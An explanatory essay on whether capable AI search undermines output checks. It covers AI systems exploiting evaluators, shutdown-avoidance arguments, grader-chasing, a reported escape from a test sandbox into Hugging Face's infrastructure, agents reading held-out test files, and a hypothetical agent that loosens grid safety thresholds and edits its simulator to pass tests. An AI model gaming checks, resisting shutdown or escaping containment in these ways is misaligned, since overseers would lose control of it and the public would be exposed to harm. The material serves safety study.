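# Whether powerful AI must search against its own safety checks, and whether verifying its outputs before acting on them prevents this

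## What it means to check an AI's output before acting on it

Checking an AI's output before acting on it is a safety practice in which a person or a program examines what the system proposes, such as a plan, a design or a piece of code, and decides whether anyone may use it. Programmers and mathematicians already treat much AI work this way. AI safety researchers disagree about how well the practice would work on more capable systems. A system that is very good at finding solutions searches through many possibilities, and the same search can turn up flaws in whatever judges the solutions. If it does so reliably, checks may protect people from weak systems but not from strong ones.

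### A control program for a water plant

Programmable logic controllers are the industrial computers that run pumps and valves in waterworks, power stations and factories. Their programs are often decades old, and many owners have lost the source code, but the plant's archive still holds a record of every input and output. Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, tested whether a language model could write a working replacement from such a record alone. In one test, on a public testbed where real controllers drive a simulated plant, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a program for a pump and a valve from 24 hours of recordings of the water-treatment process. The program's commands matched the recorded ones almost exactly over 64 hours of data that the model had not seen, with an R² (which equals 1 for a perfect match) of 0.995 for the pump and 0.997 for the valve.

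Nobody loaded that program into a working plant, but suppose a utility wants to and an engineer has to accept or reject it. Much of that decision depends on how the program was produced. The model reads a summary of the recording and writes a candidate program. Software then runs the candidate on the recorded inputs, compares its outputs with the record, and sends the model a few stretches where the two disagree. The model revises the candidate and the software checks it again, up to a total of three checks. The version that best matches the record is kept.

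This is a small search. A *search*, or optimisation, generates or compares many candidates and keeps those that score best or pass a test. Training a neural network is a search through the network's possible settings, and a model that drafts ten plans and offers the best one is also searching. Replaying the recording is a *check*, a procedure that accepts or rejects an output before someone uses it. A check can be a person, a second AI model, a suite of tests or a program that verifies proofs.

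Chang and Khan also ran their method on 47 programs from public collections, where they could compare each result with the original. Forty-three candidates reproduced the recording perfectly. On further recordings designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault or a counter at its maximum, average agreement dropped from 0.965 to 0.832, and one pulse generator that had scored 1.00 fell to 0.13. The first recordings had never exercised the relevant branches, so replaying them could not expose wrong guesses about those branches. An output that the check accepts although it is wrong or harmful is called a *false pass*. In a water plant, a branch that never runs on ordinary days may well control the pump after a fault.

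False passes can occur without a long search. Forty of the 43 perfect scores came at the first attempt, so selection had little to do with the errors behind them. In *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote controllers for simulated factory equipment with no feedback and no selection among drafts. Nearly all of the programs passed a light check of their form and their input and output signals. In 37% of the accepted cases, the simulated machinery then failed its task or broke a safety rule, so a search that kept whatever passed would start from that failure rate.

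A more elaborate check can contain the same mistake as the output it checks. In one workflow that Kim and colleagues tested, AI tools wrote a program and the properties it was tested against. Both required a receiving station to confirm receipt before the machine released a workpiece, but the station could confirm receipt only after the release. The program therefore passed its tests even though it could never finish the job.

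So an engineer who relies on a check also relies on its *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the check's guarantee to hold. For the water program, this includes the recording, the software that runs the replay, and the people who decided that agreement with the record is what matters. Chang and Khan developed the replay software with Claude, so the model whose programs were being tested had also helped build the software that tested them. They compared the software with two independent tools, and in the process found and fixed five defects in how it executed programs and an error in how it handled number widths. The written requirements also had faults. The original, human-written programs broke two of the 275 rules that came with them.

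People have to judge whether a score measures the right thing, because no amount of software testing can settle that. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), an account of AI-driven searches in mathematics, leaves it to the mathematician to design tests "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for several situations whose remedies do not carry over from one to another.

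An outside attacker can sometimes defeat safety measures by manipulating an AI's data, model or software, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries issued this guidance, which covers facilities such as dams and wastewater plants. Being good at a task gives an AI little protection against attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attackers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo in 97% of their games. A learned model used to check an AI's output may be vulnerable to similar attacks.

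In other cases the system under review tries to defeat the check. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on Cold Takes, a blog about long-run AI risk, compares this to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated operation to hide his drug use. Testers who see only behaviour have trouble telling a system that behaves well from one that only appears to.

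Sometimes a search exploits a check's errors without being aimed at them. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites programs and a fixed piece of code, the evaluator, scores them. The system then uses high-scoring programs to produce the next batch. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems and observed what they called a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems set a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but the evaluator tested an approximation at separate points, so a function could pass and still dip below zero between them. Candidates that happen to exploit this gap score higher, and the next batch is built from them.

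*Adversarial optimisation* means search that finds false passes, whether or not anything in the system intends it. FAR.AI likewise notes in its essay that the "adversary" may be only a "relatively stupid optimization process", such as the routine that adjusts a network's weights during training.

The bad program may look the same in every case, but the differences matter in practice to the engineer. Passwords and network isolation keep attackers out but don't close gaps between test points. More test points would help with an aimless search, though a deceptive system might look for another gap. Even good evidence that a model has no wish to deceive doesn't show that its output is safe, since the pulse generator passed its tests without any such wish.

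### Two views of powerful search

Some researchers hold that a powerful enough search will inherently produce deception or exploited errors. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, uses the example of a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Wentworth argues that most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values. An AI that only writes plans still has to pick from that list. Anyone checking its plans must be able to recognise the bad ones, and may have to read a great many before finding a good one. One commenter replied that the same reasoning fails for winning a chess game, so the argument must depend on the task.

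Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the related argument that the searches people want will, by default, contain searches they don't want. For example, a system that looks for any way at all to fetch coffee will, if it is capable enough, also look for ways to avoid being shut down before it gets the coffee. The entry doesn't call this conflict unavoidable, and treats designing a search without these unwanted searches as an open problem.

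The opposing view is that people can check what the search produces before it affects the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro give the boldest version in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so people can require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof with each recommendation, and can check the proof without trusting the AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of similar designs. Each has a *world model* (a mathematical description of how actions change the world), a *specification* (a formal statement of what is acceptable) and a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

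Cold Takes offers more modest measures: AI systems with deliberately limited knowledge or aims, and AI systems that criticise and supervise one another. The author calls these hopes, and has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The industrial guidance also relies on people being able to interrupt the AI. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants. They allow an AI to propose control logic, but want points at which a person can intervene when it is updating that logic.

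Wentworth's argument is about what a search turns up. Tegmark and Omohundro's is about what gets past the checker. Both could be correct.

### Removing the pressure and blocking its effects

A check is under pressure when its verdicts affect which candidates are kept. Checking an AI's output before acting on it might remove that pressure, or it might only stop bad outputs from taking effect.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts one bad program in a hundred. A single bad program then has a 1% chance of passing. If a system can write only bad programs and keeps submitting new ones until one passes, it succeeds after about a hundred tries on average. Each rejection correctly keeps a bad program out of the plant, but together the rejections also create pressure by filtering out every program until one fools the reviewer.

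A check can miss errors even when it has no influence on the output. Chang and Khan scored their candidate programs on a held-out recording that the model never saw, and they didn't give the model the results. The test still missed errors in some programs. Two early agents had opened a held-out recording before the researchers blocked access to such files, so Chang and Khan excluded both from those results. Later, they gave the model one of the rare-behaviour recordings to work from for 31 imperfect programs, and average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.98. They measured this gain on a newly generated recording, because the model had now worked to fit the first.

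If a check is correct, no amount of searching will find a wrong output that passes it. *Evolving Local Corrections* notes that "once the checker is correct", the proposing code can try anything, from fixed patterns to random tinkering. Proof is attractive because it offers such a check, provided that the trusted base is sound. A search can still exploit errors in the trusted base, especially in the model and the specification, which people write.

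Arbital's preferred approach is not to run the harmful search at all. If safety depends on the AI searching for a way out and finding none, people must have anticipated every route that a possibly superhuman search might consider. Arbital accepts containment as a fallback, like the concrete shell that engineers build around a nuclear reactor without planning to need it. An incident in July 2026 shows what can happen when safety depends on containment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the agent was pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark. The benchmark kept up the pressure on an environment that was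 meant to block the agent's effects.

It is hard to remove all pressure on an AI system to pass a check, because the results tend to influence development. FAR.AI's essay distinguishes a check that supplies the training signal, which the system learns to satisfy, from a one-off final check, which it has no chance to learn to pass by trial and error. Yet even a purely diagnostic tool creates some pressure if developers use it to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings. Cold Takes raises the same worry about tools that read a model's internal workings. Developers who shut down every system that looks unsafe inside may end up with systems that only look safe.

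### From a proposal to a decision

For the engineer at the water plant, the decision breaks down into seven pieces of work.

1. Judge the system that wrote the program, and in particular whether it is likely to work against its checks. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* calls this kind of scrutiny "process-focused" verification, as opposed to "output-focused" verification of the program itself. The less an engineer can tell from the program, the more rests on it.
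2. Estimate the risk of a false pass, given how many candidates the search went through and what it learned from each rejection.
3. Ask for outputs that people can check. The pump program is a good case: the pump switches off above a certain load or tank level, comes back on below a lower one, and changes speed gradually. An engineer can read that and argue with it.
4. Write the world model and the specification, which for a water plant means stating how fast the tank fills, how uncertain that figure is, and which levels the water must never reach.
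5. Demand a proof that the program keeps to the specification within the model, in a form that a small and well-tested program can verify.
6. Limit what the program can do even after it passes, for instance with hard bounds on pump speed and a way for operators to take over by hand.
7. Keep the check from becoming a training target. If the utility sends every rejected program back to the developer as training data, the next model will have practised on the utility's own reviewers.

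## Deciding whether a powerful AI will work against its checks

The engineer has little reason to suspect the model that wrote the pump program, since nothing in the task of matching a recording concerned the engineer. Suppose the utility then asks a far more capable system to redesign the whole plant's controls so that the plant uses a third less electricity and no tank ever runs low. That system would have to plan, and it would need the engineer's approval before its plan could be carried out. It might try to produce a plan that deserves approval, or it might try to get around the need for approval.

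### How a planner comes to evade checks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that people should expect a powerful AI to evade its checks by default. His argument starts from the difficulty of the task.

Hard tasks need a broad search over strategies. The world is complicated, so reaching even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour. Designers could try to write that behaviour down as rules, such as which valve to open at which sensor reading, but a list of rules covering every circumstance would be impossibly long. A system that chooses actions by predicting their results doesn't need such a list.

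Searching for a way to reach a goal includes searching for ways around obstacles. For example, when a valve sticks, a good planner looks for another way to route the water. Designers want this, and much of a planner's value comes from doing it well.

Safety checks can also be obstacles to a system's plan. An engineer who would veto the cheapest schedule makes that schedule less likely to run, just as a stuck valve does. The system applies the same routine to both unless its goal distinguishes the engineer from the valve.

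If designers forbid the option that scores best, the search returns the best option that the ban doesn't cover, which may be almost the same. Yudkowsky calls this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. For example, a planner that is forbidden to disable the manual override could choose a schedule under which using the override would flood the pump house.

This reasoning applies once a system represents its check in some form and has options that would influence it. Yudkowsky expects both conditions to hold for any system general enough to do very hard things in the open world. Not every system will be in conflict with its overseers, though. As one reader of his arguments pointed out, a program can play Pac-Man perfectly and harm nobody.

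### An AI that accepts its off-switch

Yudkowsky's remedy, set out on Arbital, is the *non-adversarial principle* that designers should build an AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, designers should first ask whether the AI's goals favor having the switch, and only then how to guard it. Everything the computer does follows from what people chose to run, so a program that searches for ways to hurt them is already a design failure, even if it finds none.

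An AI would have to want several things to avoid working against a shutdown button. It would have to want the button to exist, and want to stop when someone presses it. It would have to want the button's use to reflect the operators' own decisions, without wanting to sway those decisions in either direction. It would also have to want pressing the button to cause an orderly shutdown and nothing else.

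The obvious patches to the coffee-fetching system fail because each blocks one strategy and leaves a similar one open. If a clause rewards the system for having a shutdown button, it keeps the button but stops anyone from pressing it. If the clause instead rewards it for having the button pressed whenever the operators want to press it, it has a reason to keep them from wanting to. If it is rewarded for shutting down after a press, it can build a second agent beforehand to finish fetching the coffee.

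Designers could instead try to keep the AI from ever considering the button. But the button exists, and a system that looks for the best explanation of its observations will tend to infer that it does.

Arbital prefers two measures to containment: getting the AI to work out the right action in a domain, and getting it not to think about a dangerous domain at all. One test is whether the AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful and all-knowing. If it would, only its limited power and knowledge protect people. If the new controller at the water plant ever seemed to be looking for a way past the hard limits on pump speed, the engineer should treat that as a sign that some assumption about the controller was wrong, and find out which, even if the limits held.

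This advice is sensible for a builder but hard for a buyer to apply, because nobody can yet inspect a trained network and tell whether its goals include keeping its off-switch. The shutdown example is also a thought experiment about agents with explicit, formula-like goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and a fellow reader traced much of the disagreement to whether someone pictures an AI as a program that maximises a formula or as a person. Nobody knows which lines to add to such a program to make it accept correction, but people do learn to accept it. Another reader replied that people who defer to others usually get something for it, such as status, and might stop deferring if they didn't.

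### An AI that only states plans

An obvious safeguard is to have the AI write plans and leave people to carry them out. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated this with Yudkowsky in a written exchange in September 2021. Ngo expected systems trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He thought such a system might understand the world better than any human and still be much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, even if the comments in the code describe the task as an intellectual problem.

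Ngo then proposed a system that takes a situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to show people. If it favours plans that people approve, it is searching for approval, and manipulating the reader is one way to get it. Even if it avoids this and supplies exactly what people asked for, the plan still steers the world towards some outcome once somebody follows it. For a system that designs molecular machines, Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype its DNA sequences into an email instead of letting the system send them to the laboratory.

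Yudkowsky described a broken time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips, to show that the danger doesn't depend on a scheming mind. The machine has no thoughts or wishes, but following its instructions could be fatal. On this view, the danger comes from searching for a plan powerful enough to force a particular outcome, and it hardly matters who executes the plan.

Ngo agreed that solving a problem and manipulating people are the same kind of task for a planner, but doubted that every strong planner would do much of both. He suggested that training could perhaps produce one that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that to be safe, the share would have to be so small that the system never finished such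 a thought.

Ngo also suggested asking only for short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky replied that a program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world would be perfectly safe but wouldn't help. He argued that the difficulty of finding a plan matters, rather than its length, and that anyone who claims a short plan would work has to explain why people couldn't have thought of it themselves.

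Ngo also doubted that training would necessarily teach a planner to model people. If doing so earned very little extra reward compared with getting better at engineering, the skill might never develop. Yudkowsky offered human evolution as a counterexample. Our ancestors didn't have more children because they built nuclear reactors, but selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals still produced minds that could build them. Ngo replied that evolution had trained humans to survive and compete all day, and that developers would train AI quite differently. He pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning but became incoherent when it ran for long. That evidence is much weaker now, because developers train language models to act as agents over long tasks.

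Yudkowsky conceded that a planner that cared only about hypothetical problems would be somewhat safer, though ordinary training might not produce one, and anyone could give it the real world as its next hypothetical problem. He also conceded that a great many shallow patterns might add up to an AI that was superb at engineering but never grasped the larger picture that includes people, and he counted this among the more plausible miracles.

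Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, returned to the subject that November, after Shah had drafted a summary of the debate for a newsletter. According to the summary, developers keep selecting for systems that do impressive things, so they eventually get systems that plan by reasoning about consequences. Shah also wrote that this selection doesn't determine the goals of those plans, and that most goals give a system reason to survive and gain power. Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call this his main argument, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. He also rejected a line saying he accepted that systems that only produce plans might be a small improvement. He wrote that such a system is no significant improvement if its plans are strong enough for humans to save the world with them, and that if the plans are too weak to do anything drastic, the AI is "strategically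 isomorphic to a rock".

Shah agreed that reasoning about consequences makes these systems frightening, but was more hopeful. A plan that people carry out can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads. A plan-only rule therefore raises the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible, perhaps by enough for people to get the help they need before AI reaches that level. Shah expected planning ability to grow gradually out of increasingly deep rules of thumb, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, there should be a period in which AI plans are useful and people can still understand them.

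Yudkowsky's point about the executor is convincing for a plan that nobody understands. An engineer who types in a schedule without being able to follow it adds nothing to safety. An engineer who can follow it may refuse, and the section on judging outputs discusses how often people can follow such plans. Another participant in the discussion distinguished two possible accidents. The system may hand over a booby-trapped plan, or it may do harm while it is still working the plan out, for instance by seizing more computing power to think with. Reviewing the plan, however carefully, can prevent only the first kind of accident.

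### Turner on agents that chase grades

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts that some designs set an AI against its checks but denies that intelligence requires this. Turner criticizes designs in which an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* (a check that gives a score) rates them, and developers try to make the actor care about getting high ratings.

Suppose an AI's designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each of the actor's plans would produce. If training succeeds completely, the actor's only goal is to get high estimates rather than to produce diamonds. It will propose diamond mines as long as those get the highest estimates available, but a plan that tricks the grader into returning an enormous number would score even higher, and a clever actor will look for one. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner writes that robust grading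 gives the AI an incentive to search for errors in the grading procedure that make ratings too high.

Turner thinks a better grader wouldn't fix the design. Even if a panel of enhanced humans thought about each plan for 5,000 years before rating it, some plan would confuse them into giving it a huge rating, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length and people are not secure against every input. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. The exception is a grader that approves only a few plans people wrote in advance, which is hard to fool but rejects any good plan they hadn't thought of.

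Turner contrasts this actor with an agent that values diamonds themselves. In Turner's rough illustrative program, the agent starts with an empty plan and thinks of five possible changes. It predicts what each would lead to, adopts the first that yields more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. The agent rates plans along the way, but it doesn't aim for a high rating. Suppose it considers simulating a superintelligence that would persuade it that the simulation produces diamonds. If the agent can reason about its own thinking, it predicts that the simulation would leave it deluded and short of diamonds, so it goes back to improving its manufacturing. The grade-chasing actor would run the simulation, because being fooled produces the highest rating.

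A story about two schoolboys illustrates the same contrast. One mother makes her son care about working hard, while another makes hers care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first the boys behave alike. As the second boy grows cleverer, he studies his mother's judgement and notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates time spent near the teacher, so he spends his days there. Eventually he looks for arguments that would make her rate anything highly.

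Turner accepts that an agent can value the right thing and still make mistakes. When a correspondent suggested that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible, Turner agreed that this could happen. The boy would be making an error he hadn't looked for, and intelligent agents generally want to avoid such errors because the errors leave them with less of what they value.

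Turner also does not object to using grades in training. Developers might reward a model whenever it collects a diamond, and the model might come to value diamonds without ever caring about the reward. Finding out whether real training works this way requires experiments on trained models.

This answers part of Yudkowsky's argument. An agent that plans its way round a stuck valve need not be looking for errors in its own standards. But this answer is about motives, and AlphaEvolve's search exploited its evaluator without having any. Even if every candidate program had come from a model that sincerely valued correct mathematics, keeping the top scorers would still have favoured programs whose errors happened to raise their scores. The size of that effect depends on how many candidates there are and how good the check is.

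### Whether the conflict comes back

Shah and Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner had hidden the problem without solving it. They argued that any method of building a good AI uses information from people about what is good, and that this information influences which plans the AI prefers. If something goes wrong along the way, the AI will use all its intelligence to pursue a slightly different goal. Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with a son who valued challenging work, enrolled in ever harder courses and got worse and worse grades.

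The diamond case can fail in the same way. During training, the agent might put a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and come to value such pictures because the developers don't notice and reward it. Or they might reward it for making diamonds when it was actually thinking of making pretty, transparent rocks, and years later it covers the planet in clear quartz. In both cases the agent gets what it values without fooling itself, but the developers don't get the diamonds they wanted.

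Byrnes distinguished the programmer's, the AI's and the grader's ideas of a diamond. An actor that seeks high grades exploits the difference between the programmer's idea and the grader's, while an agent that values diamonds directly exploits the difference between the programmer's idea and its own. To the programmer, both seem to be looking for loopholes, but the agent that values diamonds thinks it has found an excellent new way to make them. The conflict seems to vanish in Turner's account only because that account leaves out the programmer.

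Turner replied that a direct value doesn't have to be perfect. Two people who love diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an AI devoted to someone's estimates of diamonds would not. Having different values also doesn't make an agent adversarial, just as a child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to disappoint a parent who likes latte. Turner granted that badly wrong values would be fatal, but considered that a different problem from an agent built to attack its own grader.

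Turner and Byrnes later attributed much of their disagreement to unclear writing. Planning with a grader's help is harmless in itself. Turner's criticism applies when the agent's main or only goal is to increase the grader's output.

Charles Foster, who took Turner's side in the argument with Shah, compared what has to go right in each approach. With a grader, developers need an actor that really aims at high grades and a grader that the actor can't exploit. With direct values, they need only an agent that really aims at diamonds. Shah answered that the difficulties in both approaches arise because people can't accurately judge the plans a model produces. Developers who misjudge plans during training will reward the wrong thoughts and instil the wrong values. If they can judge plans accurately, they already have a good grader. Foster thought the underlying problem was instead understanding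 the reasons behind a model's decisions. People who could see those reasons might reject a plan that existed only to fool the grader, without having to judge the plan itself.

A grader has to withstand every plan the actor ever produces, including those it produces after becoming much smarter. With direct values, accurate judgement is needed mostly during training, and afterwards the agent has its own reasons to protect what it values. Shah doubted that this difference in timing is much of an advantage, because people who could edit their own brains might well ruin themselves, and an agent that keeps getting smarter needs the same caution. A good grader could also reject any plan that made the actor stronger without improving the grader.

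Turner seems right that a capable planner need not search for errors in whatever judges it, so the grade-chasing design looks unwise. But Shah and Byrnes better describe the risk that remains for the engineer. Suppose the plant's new controller values low electricity use and slightly undervalues clean water. Fooling people is not a goal in itself for the controller, but if the engineer's review would stop a plan the controller values highly, the review is an obstacle, and Yudkowsky's argument applies again.

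### Designs that remove the motive

Some researchers have proposed systems with nothing to gain from influencing the people who check them. Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* is a question-answering system that earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the engineer asks how much water the town will use next Tuesday. A random device seals the answer with a small probability, such as 1 in 100. If the answer is sealed, nobody sees it, and on Wednesday an automatic process scores it against the meter reading. Otherwise, the engineer reads the answer and the system gets no score.

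If the chance of sealing is ε, the oracle's expected score is ε times its expected accuracy when nobody reads the answer. A sealed answer can't affect the town's water use or the engineer's opinion, so an oracle that maximises its score gives its best honest prediction. It can't tell beforehand whether an answer will be sealed, so it gives the engineer the same prediction. It has no reason to persuade the engineer or make a self-fulfilling prediction.

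The oracle can answer only a narrow range of questions, because an automatic process has to be able to score the answer. Such a process can score a forecast of tomorrow's demand but not a new control scheme, whose merits appear only when someone uses it. The oracle also describes a world in which nobody received its answer, so a forecast of a pump failure may be out of date as soon as the engineer acts on it. It learns slowly, since only one question in a hundred produces a score. Finally, it has to optimize only its score on the current question. If it also optimized later scores, it might try to raise them through the answers that people read.

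In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader design called *Scientist AI*. It is meant to explain the world from observations, without acting in it or trying to please anyone. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up science, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely each action proposed by an AI agent is to cause harm.

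Scientist AI doesn't act, so someone else has to decide what to do. Keeping those roles separate is harder than it sounds. The engineer could ask how likely a given schedule is to cut the electricity bill, then ask about a million more and choose the best. The questions and answers together would form a planner, and Yudkowsky's worry about powerful plans would apply to it even though nothing in it wanted anything. When Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, the agent it supervises may also put pressure on it by proposing actions until one gets a low estimate of harm.

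One of Ngo's suggestions in 2021 was to limit how far an AI can carry a line of thought by training it only where a long attention span brings no benefit. Yudkowsky thought such limits were worth having but easy to overrate. A tendency that training never rewarded can still appear in use. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (fragments of text) but could cope with about 4,000.

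In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that an AI with intermediate capabilities does not need motives that withstand extreme optimisation. A system that can do valuable research but cannot easily overpower people is choosing among fairly ordinary options. Its values have to lead to acceptable choices among those options, which is a much lower standard than being safe with unlimited power. Many systems that meet this standard would fail Arbital's test of sudden omnipotence.

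Carlsmith's approach gives no assurance about stronger systems. It also depends on people knowing how capable a system is, and on there being a range in which AI is strong enough to help but too weak to take over. Yudkowsky doubted that such a range would be of much use. In 2021 he expected that, once AI reached roughly human ability, it would take less than five years before someone could make it powerful enough to end the world. He also compared safely weak systems that do world-saving work to water that isn't wet. The objection has less force for a water plant, because a utility doesn't need its controller to save the world and can choose the weakest system that does the job.

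### Questions about a particular system

The engineer can't settle these debates, but some facts about a system show how far they apply to it.

**What is being maximised?** The answer should cover both the model and whatever chooses among its outputs. The vendor may have trained the model to win approval from reviewers, in which case Turner's criticism of grade-chasing is a concern. Or the model may be harmless, but the software around it may generate thousands of schedules and keep the one with the lowest predicted bill. The pump program came from a mild version of this. A vendor who can't name the quantity being maximised has given the engineer little information to judge by.

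Whether a powerful AI will work against its checks depends partly on the range of strategies open to it. A system that can write code, open files, send messages or run for days has many ways around its checks, including some that its developers never thought of, while one that can only set pump speeds within fixed limits has few. The two early agents that opened Chang and Khan's held-out recording may have done so only because they had access to the file, without meaning to cheat.

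**Does the system model its check?** The writer of the pump program knew something about the replay test but nothing about the engineer. A planner that has read the plant's review guidelines, remembers past rejections and can predict what this engineer will object to can use that knowledge to write a better plan, or one that only looks more acceptable. Keeping the information from it helps for a while, but a capable system may infer a good deal of it from what it does see, just as it might infer that a shutdown button exists.

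If the vendor's system maximises engineers' approval, can act freely on the plant's network and has learned about the reviewers, the engineer should treat a plan's persuasiveness as weak evidence that it is safe. If the system only proposes pump speeds from a short list and has no information about the reviewers, deliberate evasion is unlikely, and the engineer can concentrate on ordinary errors and on how many candidates the system searched.

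## Estimating how often a search will exploit errors in a check

Even when an AI has no wish to mislead anyone, the engineer needs some idea of how strongly a search will favour candidates that the check overrates. This depends on how many candidates there are, how common good ones are, and what kinds of mistakes the check makes. The engineer can estimate some of this in advance.

### Choosing the highest score

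Suppose the utility's software drafts 1,000 pump schedules, and a simulator scores each one by how much electricity it would save. Each score S is the schedule's true saving V plus an error E. Assume V and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator's errors then cancel out on average across all the schedules.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning schedule therefore scores about 4.6. Since V and E have equal variance, each contributes half of that score, or about 2.3 in true savings and 2.3 in simulator error. In general, the real share of the winner's score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). If the errors had three times the variance of the true savings, a quarter of the score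 would be real.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces, all the options have the same true value and only the errors differ. The chosen option's score exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't assume normally distributed errors. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best option's score. On average, the best option's score equals its true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value. The winner's score is therefore, on average, at least as high as its own true value.

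The disappointment shrinks when the options differ a lot, because the best one then usually scores highest despite the errors. It also shrinks when the options share the same error, which raises or lowers every score together.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and moving it towards the value expected beforehand. For the pump schedules, that means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change which schedule ranks first. With errors of this kind, a longer search is still worth running. Searching a million schedules instead of 1,000 would raise the winner's real saving from 2.3 to 3.4, although the overstatement would grow by the same amount.

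### Errors that are occasionally enormous

That reassuring result depends on the errors following a bell curve, where very large values are extremely rare. Some errors have *heavy tails*, which means that huge errors are uncommon but occur far more often than a bell curve would predict. For example, a simulator might be accurate to within a few percent on almost every schedule, but report an enormous saving when a tank runs empty because it divides by a number close to zero.

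Suppose the true savings still follow the bell curve, but the error exceeds 10 for one schedule in 1,000. A true saving above 10 occurs about once in 10²³ schedules, so if the search finds a schedule scoring above 10, the error almost certainly produced that score. The schedule's true saving is then about what the engineer would get by picking one at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for the expected true value of candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, this expected value returns to the average of all candidates if the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one. It grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit. In the heavy-tailed case, a little selection can still help, so a short search may end with a better schedule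 than a long one.

Developers often try to limit the effect of such errors by penalising a model during training for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after training. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave as before almost all the time but very rarely produce an output with an extremely high false score. This can raise its average score without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

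Keeping the best of n samples is safer in this respect, because it can multiply an output's probability by at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proved that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of scores, including some with fairly heavy tails.

Only measurement can show whether the errors of real checks have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are graders trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and even a search for high-scoring strings of text raised them only modestly. However, the models were small by current standards, and the result describes their scores, not their errors.

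A weaker point here is the assumption that errors are independent of true value. It ensures that selecting for high scores does no worse on average than choosing at random, but without it, selection can do worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Loosening the thresholds raises the score but also makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The engineer should therefore look for actions that would improve the score by damaging the plant, such as running a pump past its service limit to avoid the cost of starting another.

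### Measurements on reward models

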